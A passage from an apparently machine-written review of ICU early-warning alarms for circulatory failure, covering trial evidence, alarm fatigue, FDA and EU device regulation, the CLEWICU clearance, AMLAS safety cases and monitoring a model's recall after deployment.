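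But 77% of these "arrests" were deaths without any attempt at resuscitation. Some of those patients probably died after staff had decided to stop treatment, but they can't be identified from the records. The AUROC was 0.980 for deaths without resuscitation and 0.870 for arrests with it. An alarm is most useful for the second group, because staff were still trying to keep those patients alive.

The main analysis also left out earlier time points from patients who went on to have an arrest. When the team counted these as negatives, precision at a score of 66 fell from 33% to 13%. In 58% of admissions with an arrest, the score was already above 66 when the 12-hour window opened, and it first crossed that level a median of 81 hours before the arrest. For many patients, the alarm would therefore have been on for days, and staff could have used it to recognise that someone was very ill but not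 to decide when to act.

Gim and colleagues say that the study doesn't measure effects on treatment or patients, and they call for prospective studies. The word "trial" in the title could still mislead a hospital deciding whether to buy the model.

### What alarms have done for patients

The review *Utilizing Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care* describes an older trial that did measure deaths, in which Shimabukuro and colleagues randomised 142 ICU patients to a machine-learning sepsis alarm or to a control group. In hospital, 9.0% of the alarm group died, compared with 21.3% of the control group. The average stay was 10.3 days in the alarm group and 13 days in the control group.

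These percentages represent 6 deaths among the 67 patients in the alarm group and 16 among the other 75. Two more deaths in the alarm group would have made the difference statistically inconclusive. The fall of more than half is also much larger than an alarm seems likely to achieve, because an alarm helps only those patients whom staff would otherwise have treated too late. The trial is weak evidence for buying an alarm, though it justifies running a larger trial.

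Randomised trials in emergency departments have found smaller benefits. The 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes one with 598 sepsis patients, in which an automatic warning also notified a pharmacist. The median time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the warning and 3.0 hours in the control group. Patients in the warning group spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 in the control group. The trial tested the warning and the pharmacist together, so the benefit may depend on having someone assigned to respond.

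In a cluster-randomised trial at a Thai hospital, 68.4% of sepsis patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour, compared with 60.1% of the controls. The median time to antibiotics was only four minutes shorter in the alert group, at 46 minutes rather than 50. To show that faster antibiotics benefit patients, a trial has to measure deaths or days in hospital. Trials that analyse only patients with sepsis also risk bias, because if the alert leads staff to diagnose milder cases, the alert group will look healthier even if the alert helps no one.

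Two non-randomised studies on ordinary wards had results in the same direction. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality among inpatients* (Xi, 2026) summarises a study by Nahass and colleagues of a system that automatically calls the hospital's emergency team. There were more call-outs and fewer deaths, but the study shows only an association.

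*Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients on clinical outcomes* (Subbe, Duller and Bellomo, 2017) compared patients on the wards of a British hospital before and after it introduced automatic alerts for abnormal vital signs. Notifications to the emergency team rose from 405 to 524, and more of them led to fluids, antibiotics or drugs to open the airways. Deaths fell from 173 of 2,139 patients (8.1%) to 147 of 2,263 (6.5%), though part of the fall could reflect other changes over time.

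Orders not to attempt resuscitation rose from 99 to 135 in the same study. That may have been good care, since an alert brings a senior team to patients whose wishes nobody had discussed. It could also be the first step of a self-fulfilling prediction, in which patients die because staff limited treatment in response to the score. A trial of an ICU alarm should therefore count decisions to limit treatment in both groups and check whether staff cited the score as a reason.

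For lung failure, the review *Artificial intelligence-driven decision support for patients with acute respiratory failure* found six studies of AI tools in use. Three were randomised, and three found clearly better outcomes. Beacon matters because none of the trials described here tested an alarm for circulatory failure in intensive care.

### Alarm fatigue and over-reliance

Alarm fatigue means that staff respond more slowly, or not at all, after too many alarms that need no action. ICUs already have this problem. Gim and colleagues cite about 187 audible monitor alarms per bed per day, of which only 15% are clinically relevant. In a 20-bed unit, that comes to about 3,700 alarms a day. The 40 to 60 false alarms a day that circEWS might add would increase that total by less than 2%, but staff would have to reassess a patient for each one, which takes much longer than silencing a monitor.

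Widely used alerts can be inaccurate and go off too often. The review *From Algorithm to Bedside* describes a test of the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals have used. The model gave alerts in 18% of all hospital stays but missed two thirds of patients with sepsis. A hospital may also need to switch off an alert at short notice. ACP Internist reports that one hospital did this with its sepsis alerts during the first wave of COVID-19.

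Trials provide little evidence on how staff behaviour changes over time. The 9.4% survey response rate in Los Angeles suggests that clinicians may ignore anything optional. A trial that finds no benefit may therefore have tested an alarm that nobody used, as may have happened in the pilot trial of the Hypotension Prediction Index. Researchers should report the share of warnings that staff answered, how long they took to respond and what they changed. If staff take five minutes to respond in the first month and 20 in the sixth, the alarm is losing its effect even if its precision has stayed the same.

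The opposite problem is over-reliance, or automation bias, where staff defer to the model when their own judgement would have been right. In an ICU, the greater danger is probably false reassurance. A nurse who is uneasy about a patient may wait because the score is low.

The Malmö design makes it possible to measure this, because the model runs on both groups. Researchers can compare how quickly staff in each group treated patients whose circulation failed without a warning from the model. If treatment came later in the group whose staff could see the scores, the low scores probably delayed it. These cases will be few, so the comparison needs a large trial, but an average across all patients could easily hide the harm.

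## Meeting medical device rules

A company needs clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell an alarm for circulatory instability in the United States. The FDA regulates software intended to help diagnose, treat or prevent disease, but it does not require a trial showing that such an alarm helps patients. The European Union has its own device law and will add separate requirements for AI in 2028.

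### The US exemption for decision support

In 2016, Congress exempted some software that only supports a clinician's decision from medical device rules. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency applies the exemption. The current version, dated 29 January 2026, makes a small correction to the one that replaced the 2022 guidance earlier that month. The guidance isn't legally binding, but it shows which products FDA intends to pursue. To be exempt, software must meet all four criteria in the table.

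| Exempt software must | How an ICU model can fail |
|---|---|
| Not analyse medical images, or signals or patterns from a measuring device | It uses repeated readings, such as hourly heart rates |
| Display or analyse ordinary medical information | Repeated readings don't count as ordinary information |
| Support a clinician's judgement without directing it | It sounds an alarm for one specific condition |
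| Let the clinician check the basis for its recommendations | The clinician has no time to check, or can't see which inputs mattered |

The FDA treats a single blood pressure or potassium result as ordinary medical information and repeated measurements as a pattern, though it acknowledges a continuum between the two. In one of its examples, software that takes hourly heart rates and oxygen readings from a patient's record and alerts staff to deterioration is a device. circEWS, with a new value every five minutes, would clearly be a device by the same reasoning.

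An alarm for sepsis or another life-threatening condition remains a device even if it uses only ordinary medical information, because the decision is urgent. The FDA reasons that a clinician who has to act quickly is unlikely to have time to check a recommendation, and that people are more likely to rely too heavily on automated advice in urgent situations.

The main change in 2026 was that FDA will not enforce device rules for software that gives a single recommendation, if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). This changes little for intensive care, because the exception doesn't cover time-critical events, as Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) points out. For example,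 FDA won't enforce the rules for software that predicts heart attacks and similar events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but it will enforce them if the same software predicts an event in the next 24 hours. An eight-hour warning of circulatory failure falls within that limit.

The rules are less clear for mortality models. FDA won't enforce them for software that estimates 90-day and one-year mortality after a lung transplant to help doctors and patients plan, but it will for software that predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements and is meant to guide immediate escalation of care. A first-day estimate that doctors use only to discuss a patient's prognosis falls between these examples. The estimate isn't urgent, but the hourly readings it uses probably form a pattern, so its developer should ask FDA before relying on the exemption. A score that managers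 use only to compare units is probably not a device, since nobody uses it to diagnose or treat a patient.

Machine-learning software can qualify for the exemption. If the use isn't urgent, a developer can meet the fourth criterion by describing in plain language how the model works, what data it learned from and how well it performed in tests. The software should also show the clinician the relevant patient data and any missing or unexpected inputs. A model with hundreds of trees is difficult to explain this way, but it can be done.

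### European device law and the AI Act

The EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation has no equivalent exemption for decision support. Its definition of a device includes software intended for the prediction or prognosis of disease, so it covers most mortality models that doctors use for individual patients.

The European Commission (2025) describes the regulation's four risk classes as low (I), low to medium (IIa), medium to high (IIb) and high (III). Rule 11 puts software that informs diagnosis or treatment in at least class IIa. The software moves up to IIb if the resulting decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health, and to III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. An alarm for circulatory failure seems to belong in IIb or III, since a missed failure can kill. An independent organisation called a notified body must assess any product in class IIa or above before the company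 can sell it.

A hospital that builds a model for its own patients can avoid this assessment under an exemption for in-house devices. The hospital has to run a quality management system, document the device and justify why no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs. It loses the exemption if it transfers the model to another legal entity, such as a neighbouring hospital.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for makers of "high-risk" systems. These include AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, if the device needs assessment by a notified body. Most ICU prediction models on sale will therefore be high-risk, and their makers will have to meet requirements for risk management, training data, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy.

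These duties do not yet apply. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them for medical devices by a year, to 2 August 2028, partly because the technical standards were late. Companies that follow these standards can presume that they comply with the corresponding parts of the Act. By October 2026 only one standard, on quality management, was available, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the European Parliament's research service keeps up to date.

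The same amendment took most machinery out of the direct scope of the high-risk rules, but medical devices remain fully in scope, as the law firm Freshfields notes. By 2 August 2027, the European Commission must specify where device law already gives equal protection, so that makers don't have to meet the same requirement twice.

A model on the EU market before August 2028 has to meet the new duties only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. A maker that sells to public hospitals should check whether they count as public authorities.

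Part of the amendment allows developers of high-risk systems to use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias if other data is not enough and they follow strict safeguards. Without such data, a European developer could not check whether a model underestimates risk in patients whose pulse oximeters read too high.

Both laws could change again. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would amend the device regulation and the AI Act's list of product laws, so a company should check the status of both laws before planning for the 2028 date.

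### How CLEWICU got its clearance

CLEWICU, from the Israeli company CLEW Medical, predicts whether an ICU patient will become unstable enough within eight hours to need vasopressors or inotropes (drugs that strengthen the heartbeat). A second model labels patients as being at low risk of deterioration. The software receives data from hospital records and bedside monitors and shows its results on a web page for the whole unit. The FDA cleared the current version on 13 January 2024 under the number K233216 (FDA, 2024).

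The company used a procedure called 510(k), in which it shows that a new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, known as the predicate. The two must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not raise new questions of safety or effectiveness. The company therefore doesn't have to show that patients do better with the new device than they would without either device.

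The predicate was an earlier version of CLEWICU. The new version's models used 50 input features, down from 80, and hospitals could also use it in other critical care areas, such as emergency resuscitation rooms and recovery units. Other companies can use the same clearance to support their own products. FDA's *510(k) Summary K212219* (2021) lists the first CLEWICU as a secondary predicate for another product, the AHI System.

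CLEW Medical tested the retrained models on stored records from two hospital systems, using the same minimum scores as in the first clearance. The models received the data from each stay in time order, so each prediction used only the data available by then. In the table, recall for the low-risk model is the share of truly low-risk cases that it labels low-risk.

| | Minimum | University of Massachusetts (6,534 stays) | MIMIC-III (5,069 stays) |
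|---|---|---|---|
| Instability: recall | 60% | 63% | 69% |
| Instability: precision | 10% | 12% | 10% |
| Instability: specificity | none | 93% | 87% |
| Low risk: recall | 25% | 47% | 35.5% |
| Low risk: specificity | 90% | 90.5% | 90% |

At a precision of 10%, staff get nine false notifications for each true one, and at 12% they get about seven. The model also missed 37% of events in the Massachusetts data and 31% in MIMIC-III.

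The minimums apply to the best estimates and don't allow for statistical error. The margin of error for recall in Massachusetts ran from 59% to 67%, and for precision in MIMIC-III from 9% to 11%, so either true figure could be slightly below its minimum. The company's summary also leaves out the older version's scores, so readers can't tell whether removing 30 features made the model less accurate.

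The low-risk label may be more dangerous than the false notifications because a wrong label could falsely reassure staff. At a specificity of 90%, the model wrongly gives the label in about one in ten cases where the patient is not at low risk.

### Whether a precision of 10% is tolerable

The burden on staff depends on how many notifications there are as well as how many are false. The company's summary gives no alarm rate, but the margins of error allow a rough estimate. For recall, they are about as wide as one would expect with 560 events in Massachusetts and 670 in MIMIC-III. If each event and each notification counts once, the number of notifications is:

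notifications = events × recall ÷ precision

That gives about 2,900 notifications in Massachusetts (0.45 per stay) and 4,600 in MIMIC-III (0.9 per stay). If the average stay lasts three days, a 20-bed unit would get three to six notifications a day, nearly all of them false.

This is far fewer than the 40 to 60 false alarms a day that circEWS might give in a unit of the same size. The comparison suggests that low precision alone is a poor reason to reject CLEWICU. It doesn't show which system is better, because the two predict different events and circEWS catches about 90% of its events. On these estimates, CLEWICU would give a true notification about every two or three days. A few wasted visits a day may still be acceptable if the true notification gives staff time to prevent a collapse, but the clearance includes no evidence on whether it does.

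### What the clearance did not require

The 2024 summary lists evidence from software tests and the study of stored records. It includes no controlled trial, so it can't show that the notifications lead to earlier treatment or fewer deaths.

FDA also did not require recent data. MIMIC-III ends in 2012, so its newest records were at least 11 years old when FDA decided. The summary doesn't include the dates of the University of Massachusetts stays or how the company chose 5,069 stays from a database with more than 40,000 patients. Both sets of patients came from Massachusetts, so a buyer in Texas or Florida has no published result from a hospital in its region.

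The summary also doesn't include performance figures for the new settings. The company argued that staff in all critical care areas have similar training and that installation would be the same everywhere. These arguments support the claim that staff can operate the software, but not that the model is accurate. A patient in a recovery unit may have low blood pressure because an anaesthetic is wearing off, and a model tested on ICU patients may misjudge the risk.

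Innolitics' *CLEWICU System* reproduces the FDA's specific rules for this type of device. The maker has to analyse possible hazards, test the model on an independent dataset and use clinical data that represent the intended patients. It also has to assess the risk that users will misinterpret the output. The 2024 summary reports no new assessment of this kind, perhaps because the changes were to the models and settings. Even a good assessment of whether nurses understand a screen can't show how they will respond after many false notifications.

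The argument for requiring so little depends on the product's stated use. CLEWICU's predictions are "for reference only", and clinicians should never base treatment on them alone. If staff follow that instruction, a false notification leads to an unnecessary visit to the patient, and a patient whose event is missed still gets ordinary monitoring. The company also doesn't claim that the software saves lives, so it would be odd for FDA to demand proof that it does.

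CLEWICU's label relies on clinicians to weigh each prediction against everything else they know, but they may not do this in a busy unit. Under FDA's guidance on decision support, urgent software doesn't qualify for the exemption from device rules because clinicians are unlikely to have time to check its advice. These two assumptions conflict, and only a study of staff using the software would show which is closer to the truth. A hospital can reasonably treat the clearance as permission to test the product on its own patients, starting with a period when staff don't see the predictions.

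### Changing a cleared model

A company normally has to make a new submission before changing a device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. This is awkward for a model that may need retraining for each hospital's records. The 510k Database (2026), an independent website, lists 107 days from submission to decision for CLEWICU in 2024.

A predetermined change control plan lets a company make planned changes without repeated submissions. The company describes the changes in advance, along with the tests that each must pass, and FDA reviews the plan as part of the clearance. In its general guidance on such plans for AI software, finalised in December 2024, FDA asks for three parts: a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

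FDA approved CLEWICU's plan with the 2024 clearance. The table applies it to some invented cases.

| Change | Within the plan? |
|---|---|
| Retrain for a hospital that measures lactate less often | Yes |
| Retrain with a new type of monitoring data | Yes |
| Retrain on newer patients to catch more events | Yes, if the other scores hold |
| Predict instability 12 hours ahead instead of eight | No |
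| Change the rule for raising a notification | No |
| Use the software for children | No |

Each retrained model must meet the same minimums as the cleared one, which are 60% recall and 10% precision for instability, and 25% recall and 90% specificity for low risk. The company must test it on data completely independent of the training data. The test patients must come from at least three geographically diverse sites, with no more than half from any one site. This is stricter than the clearance test, which used two hospital systems in Massachusetts.

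However, the plan lets the company adjust the minimum for precision to the event rate. This is statistically reasonable, because precision falls when events are rarer, even if the model is no worse. The MIMIC-III figures imply that about 2.1% of the cases the company scored were events. If that rate halved while recall and specificity stayed the same, precision would drop to about 5%, or 18 false notifications for each true one. The published plan gives no formula for the adjustment and no lower limit, so a retrained model could produce a far higher share of false notifications and still comply.

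The published minimums also leave out calibration, the number of notifications per bed and results by patient group. A new version could meet the minimums overall while missing more events in neurological patients than the old version did. The plan does include validation when the company installs the software at a hospital, and a buyer should ask to see those results for each patient group.

The company needs a new clearance for any change outside the plan's limits that alters the intended use in a major way or could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Selling the changed product without that clearance would break federal law.

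The EU's AI Act has a similar provision for systems that keep learning after they go on sale. Changes that the maker set out at the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications, so they don't require a new assessment.

### Other cleared products

The FDA has cleared other software that warns when patients may deteriorate, but the outcomes predicted and the warning times differ. Innolitics describes the Global Hypoperfusion Index, which predicts 10 to 15 minutes ahead whether the oxygen saturation of blood returning to the heart will fall to 60% or below for at least a minute. The listing includes no change control plan, so a significant change to the algorithm would need a new submission.

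eCART covers adults on ordinary wards and warns of death or transfer to an ICU. Innolitics notes that it calculates a new score whenever staff record a vital sign, using only validated data from the record. This protects the score from some sensor errors but ties it to how often nurses chart. A transfer to the ICU is also partly a decision by staff, so a hospital with few free ICU beds would record fewer events even if its patients were just as ill.

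As of May 2026, CLEW Medical's latest clearance in the 510k Database was from January 2024. The model may have changed since then, because changes within the plan need no new submission. To know what it is buying, a hospital would need to ask the company for the version number, the date of the last retraining and the test results for that version.

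## Making the safety case and monitoring the model in use

A hospital has to decide whether the version it is buying is safe enough for its own patients. A safety case sets out the reasons for that decision as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated place. Engineers in aerospace, rail and nuclear power already write safety cases.

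A safety case starts from a main claim, such as "this alarm is acceptably safe for adults in our unit". The team breaks the claim into smaller ones until it can support each one with evidence, such as a test result, and lists the assumptions behind the claims. If the team assumed that all patients are adults and the unit starts admitting children, the safety case no longer holds.

### How AMLAS builds the argument

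*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes a University of York method for writing a safety case for a machine-learning component. The method has six stages, and a team that finds a problem in one stage may have to return to an earlier one.

| Stage | What the team does | Invented example for a circulatory-failure alarm |
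|---|---|---|
| Scope | Describes the system, its surroundings and what the model must do to keep people safe | Staff get a warning in time to examine the patient |
| Safety requirements | Turns this into numbers that a test can check | Recall of 90%, even when the last lactate is six hours old |
| Data | Specifies and checks the data | Recent patients, with enough cases of sepsis, bleeding and heart failure |
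| Training | Records how it chose and tuned the model | Reasons for using boosted trees and for the alarm threshold |
| Verification | Tests the model on data its developers have not seen | A separate team tests it on a second hospital's patients |
| Deployment | Connects the model to the live system and plans for errors | Silent running, and a plan for a broken data link |

The safety requirements must cover both performance and robustness, which is the model's ability to work on inputs somewhat different from its training data. For verification, the team keeps a log to show that the developers never saw the test data. The more critical the model, the more independent the testers should be of the developers, and for the most critical models they should work for a different organisation.

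The description of the surroundings matters a great deal in intensive care. For example, Hawkins and colleagues note that models predicting death in ICU patients with COVID-19 are very sensitive to a hospital's admission criteria, which vary with how full the unit is.

AMLAS covers only the machine-learning component. It assumes that someone has already worked out correctly what the wider system needs from the model, so a team can follow every stage and still show only that the model meets the wrong requirements. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* and list several open questions, including how to choose precise numbers for safety requirements and how to monitor whether the evidence stays valid.

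### AMLAS applied to sepsis treatment

The AI Clinician recommends doses of fluid and vasopressor for patients with sepsis. It learned from past records which doses tended to precede survival. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) applied parts of AMLAS to this system. With expert advice, they defined four hazardous decisions, each to give too much or too little of a treatment.

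Doctors made some of these decisions often. When MAP was below 55 mmHg, they gave little or no fluid and no vasopressor at 53.7% of time points. When patients had normal blood pressure, high pressure in the large veins near the heart and more than 10 litres of fluid already accumulated, doctors gave the maximum dose of fluid at 37.4% of time points.

Across 984,269 time points from MIMIC-III, doctors made a hazardous decision 21,489 times, and the original AI Clinician recommended one 20,079 times. The team retrained the model with a penalty for such decisions, which cut its hazardous recommendations to 18,929, 12% fewer than the doctors made.

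This evidence is weaker than it looks because the team counted the decisions in the training data, and the penalty targeted the same decisions that the test counted. Some of those decisions may also have been right, since doctors sometimes aim for a high blood pressure after bleeding around the brain, and the data probably included some dying patients whom staff had chosen not to treat for low pressure. The team did not measure whether patients did worse after a hazardous decision, and it left out AMLAS's data and live-testing stages. The study is a useful example of turning clinical worries into requirements that a computer can count, but it is only part of a safety case.

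### Hazard analysis

The safety requirements should come from a list of what could go wrong. For medical devices, the international standard ISO 14971 (ISO, 2019) sets out how a manufacturer should identify hazards, estimate and evaluate the risks, control them and check that the controls work.

A glossary from the software company Scilife defines a hazard as a potential source of harm and a hazardous situation as one that exposes someone to a hazard. If the alarm gives a low score to a patient whose circulation is about to fail, that score is the hazard. The hazardous situation begins when a nurse sees no alarm and puts off checking the patient. The harm may be kidney damage or death. Risk combines the probability of that harm with its severity.

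Where possible, the maker should design the device so that the hazardous situation can't occur, as Trevino explains in an article on the standard. For example, a screen that never labels patients "low risk" can't wrongly reassure staff with that label. Some risk always remains, and the maker has to weigh it against the expected benefit to patients.

In June 2026, ISO (2026) published guidance on applying the standard to machine learning. It excludes devices that use large language models, so it would not cover a system like ICUGuardian. In the final draft, ISO (2025) advised developers to set acceptance criteria at the start of a project. A team that sets them after seeing the results can choose thresholds the model has already met.

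Other hazard analysis methods focus on how people and machines interact. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) applies one of them, STPA (system-theoretic process analysis), to a model that predicts sepsis in very premature babies before staff suspect it. A Dutch hospital was developing the model and running it silently at the time.

### A safety case for a 20-bed unit

Suppose a 20-bed adult unit with 1,000 admissions a year wants to adopt a circulatory-failure alarm. At the rate in the HiRID benchmark, about 250 of its patients a year would have a circulatory failure. Half of the first failures in that benchmark began within two hours of admission, when an alarm has little data. The unit therefore judges the alarm on first failures that begin later, about 125 a year.

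At a recall of 90%, the alarm would miss about 12 of these. If staff respond late to one in five missed failures because they trusted the alarm, and one in ten late responses causes lasting harm, the alarm would cause lasting harm about once every four years. At a recall of 75%, that rises to about once every 19 months. The unit has to guess the one-in-five and one-in-ten figures at first and correct them from live use, but the calculation gives it a basis for choosing a minimum recall.

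The unit's main claim is that the alarm is acceptably safe as a prompt to examine a patient when used alongside the usual monitoring. The claim covers all the unit's adult patients except neurosurgical patients. The tables list the main hazards and what the unit does about them. All the limits are invented.

| Hazard | Possible cause | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Missed event | The model works poorly for this type of patient, or nobody has measured lactate | The usual monitoring and nursing rounds continue unchanged |
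| False alarm leads to needless fluid or drugs | Lactate is high for another reason, or doctors are aiming for a low blood pressure | The alarm recommends no treatment, and a doctor examines the patient before ordering any |
| Stale data | The laboratory link is slow, or a monitor has lost its connection | The screen shows the age of key inputs and hides the alarm status if the blood pressure is over 15 minutes old |
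| Silent outage | The server has stopped, and staff think the unit is having a quiet night | A separate program checks every minute for new scores and signals a fault if there are none |
| Over-reliance | Staff take the lack of an alarm as proof that a patient is stable | The screen never shows "low risk", and training includes cases that the alarm missed |

| Hazard | Measurable requirement | What old records can show | What needs live evidence |
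|---|---|---|---|
| Missed event | Recall of 90%, with 75% unacceptable | Recall on the unit's recent patients, by group | Recall during silent running |
| Needless treatment | At most 30 alarms a day, and an examination before every treatment prompted by an alarm | Alarms per day and precision | What staff did after each alarm |
| Stale data | No alarm status based on a blood pressure over 15 minutes old | How the software handles delayed data in a replay | How long real data take to arrive |
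| Silent outage | Staff know within five minutes | Nothing | Drills in which technicians stop the server |
| Over-reliance | Staff treat failures without an alarm as quickly as before | Treatment times before the alarm | Treatment times with the alarm in use |

A unit can rule out an alarm early by replaying old records through it. If the replay produced 40 to 60 false alarms a day, as circEWS might, the alarm would fail the second requirement. The unit would then have to raise the threshold, which lowers recall, or look for another product.

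A patient's record leaves out much of what a doctor can see. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Sepsis* gives the example of fluid losses that cannot be recorded electronically. Software may therefore recommend more fluid when the doctor can see that the patient is already waterlogged.

Over-reliance is harder to predict. *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* describes how five clinicians responded to a sepsis case. They were sceptical of AI advice on routine first steps and more open to it on complex decisions, such as which vasopressor to use. If this pattern is typical, staff may rely on software most when its advice is hardest to check. Five clinicians are too few to tell whether it is, and none of them was a nurse.

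### What the unit monitors

Paterson and colleagues distinguish two kinds of monitoring. Online monitoring compares the running model with its safety requirements, so that the system can switch to a fallback if the model violates a requirement. Offline monitoring is used to check whether the requirements still make sense. For example, if the unit lowers its blood pressure target for older patients, the alarm may still meet a requirement that no longer describes a dangerous state.

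| What the unit checks | How often | Who reviews it | What triggers action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing, late or unusual inputs | Every minute, by software | Technician on call | Suspend if five or more beds lack a current blood pressure for 15 minutes |
| Alarms per day | Weekly | Senior nurse | Review above 30, suspend above 60 |
| Missed failures | Each case within a week, and the total every 14 weeks | ICU doctor | Review at seven, suspend at ten |
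| Calibration | Every year | Statistician | Review if observed and predicted failures clearly differ |
| Recall and false alarms by patient group | Every year | Hospital safety committee | Switch off the alarm for a group with unacceptable results |
| Serious harm linked to the alarm | At once | Doctor in charge | Suspend after one case until someone has investigated |

The 14 weeks come from a sample-size calculation. Suppose the unit wants to notice if recall has fallen from 90% to 75%. It accepts a 5% chance of raising a concern when nothing has changed, and wants an 80% chance of noticing a real fall of this size. With the usual normal approximation, the number of failures it needs is:

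n = [(1.645 × √(0.90 × 0.10) + 0.842 × √(0.75 × 0.25)) ÷ (0.90 − 0.75)]² ≈ 33

The figure 1.645 corresponds to the 5% and 0.842 to the 80%. With 125 failures a year, or 2.4 a week, the unit needs about 14 weeks to detect a fall of this size, and much longer to detect a smaller one.

| Recall falls from 90% to | Failures needed | Time in this unit |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 33 | 14 weeks |
| 80% | 69 | 29 weeks |
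| 85% | 253 | about two years |

The unit can raise a concern if the alarm misses seven or more of 33 failures. The exact probability of this is about 4% for an alarm with 90% recall and about 75% for one with 75% recall, slightly lower than the approximation gives. Over ten such checks, an alarm with 90% recall would have about a one-in-three chance of failing at least one. Seven misses should therefore lead to a review, while ten are enough to suspend the alarm.

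The same check takes longer for a single patient group, over a year if the group accounts for a quarter of the failures. A rough check of calibration, with 50 to 100 failures, takes five to ten months. Several hospitals using the same version could pool their results, but they would have to count failures in the same way, and the average could hide a problem at one hospital.

Monitoring the model's inputs reveals data problems much faster than monitoring its recall. If a laboratory link breaks, staff can see the same day that lactate results have stopped arriving, whereas the effect on recall might take months to appear.

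### When staff act on the alarms

These calculations assume that the alarm doesn't change who has a circulatory failure, but a useful alarm does. Suppose 100 patients would have a circulatory failure and the alarm warns of 90 of them. If staff prevent 60 of those 90, the record shows 30 failures with a warning and 10 without. Raw recall is then 30 out of 40, or 75%, instead of 90%, and the unit would wrongly conclude that the alarm had become unacceptable.

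Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, show how large this effect can become. They took a published model for hospital patients and simulated staff treating more of the patients it flagged. As treatment became more frequent and more effective, the model's AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.24, although its predictions had not changed.

Their paper, published in June 2026, proposes a correction based on causal inference, a set of methods for estimating what would have happened under different treatment. The analyst first estimates how many events the model prevented. Written as counts, this is:

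prevented events = (patients treated now × average fall in their risk) − (patients treated before × average fall in their risk)

The analyst then adds these events back:

corrected recall = 1 − missed events ÷ (recorded events + prevented events)

corrected precision = (recorded events after an alarm + prevented events) ÷ alarms

Suppose the alarm sounds for 300 of 1,000 patients. Before the unit had the alarm, staff treated 200 of every 1,000 patients early, which lowered their risk by an average of 20 percentage points and so prevented 40 failures. They now treat 400 early, and the average reduction is 25 points, which prevents 100 failures. The alarm has therefore prevented 60 more. If the record contains 30 failures after an alarm and 10 without one, adding the 60 prevented failures gives 90 after an alarm and 100 in total. The corrected recall is then 90 ÷ 100 = 90%, and the corrected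 precision is 90 ÷ 300 = 30%. The raw precision is 30 ÷ 300 = 10%.

The effect of treatment is hard to estimate because the record may not contain all of the doctors' reasons for treating a patient. If the analyst estimated the current reduction at 20 points instead of 25, the corrected recall would be 87.5% and the corrected precision 23%.

The method also requires a yes-or-no outcome and a single prediction per patient, and it assumes that the model affects staff only through its alarms. An ICU alarm may not meet these conditions. An alarm that updates every five minutes makes many predictions per patient, and a screen that shows the changing score lets the model affect staff without an alarm. The unit could apply the method to one prediction per patient, for example at six hours, but that would leave most alarms unchecked.

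Ansari and colleagues tested the correction on a million simulated patients treated by 100 simulated clinicians, and the corrected figures closely followed the true ones. This shows that the formulas work when their assumptions hold, but not that a hospital could estimate the treatment effect well enough from its own records.

If staff respond only to alarms, the alarm doesn't change what happens to patients who never set one off. The number of missed failures is therefore a fairer measure than raw recall, and it is useful even without the full method. In the 20-bed unit, a recall of 90% would lead to three or four missed failures every 14 weeks and a recall of 75% to about eight, however many of the other failures staff prevent. The monitoring table counts missed failures for this reason. The count also depends on how many patients the unit admits and how sick they are, so the unit has to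 adjust its limits if either changes. It would also rise if staff neglected patients without an alarm, which the unit would want to know.

Each alternative has drawbacks. A hospital could withhold alarms from a random group of patients, which gives an unbiased comparison, but this becomes hard to justify once the alarm is part of normal care. It could track deaths instead, but a change in deaths may have nothing to do with the model. Statistical tests for a change in performance don't show how large the change is, and Ansari and colleagues report that one such test works less well the more clinicians trust the model.

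The unit should also record how often staff act on alarms, as Balcarcel and colleagues recommend. Successful treatment is a likely explanation for a fall in recorded precision if staff act on nearly all alarms, but not if they ignore most of them.

### Suspending and updating the alarm

The doctor or nurse in charge of a shift should be able to suspend the alarm without asking the project team. The unit then returns to standard care, meaning the bedside monitors' own alarms, regular nursing checks and doctors' rounds. If managers have cut night-time checks because the alarm seemed reliable, the unit has no safe fallback, so the safety case should forbid such cuts. After a suspension, the unit finds the cause, runs the corrected system silently and records who decided to turn it back on.

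The log must record, with every score, the version of the model, the alarm threshold and the version of the file that matches local codes to the model's inputs. Without these, nobody can tell whether a circulatory failure was missed because of the model or because a laboratory code had changed. The unit should also keep the previous version of the model ready to reinstall.

Hawkins and colleagues require the team to repeat the deployment stage for every update. The team should run a retrained model silently beside the old one and test it on patients who were not in its training data. Retraining on records from after the alarm went live is risky because treatment creates feedback loops. The maker of a commercial product may retrain the model under its change control plan, so the hospital's contract should require notice before each new version. Frequent updates also make monitoring harder,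 because if the maker changes the model every three months, this unit will never have 33 failures under one version.

Staff should report near misses as well as harm. A useful report includes the time, the inputs, the score, the model version, what the screen showed and what staff did. Some hazards are found only through such reports. Paterson and colleagues describe an AI tool for diagnosing prostate cancer that correctly found cancer but marked too little of the affected tissue. The designers had not foreseen this, and the team had to revisit its hazard analysis.

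### Who is responsible for what

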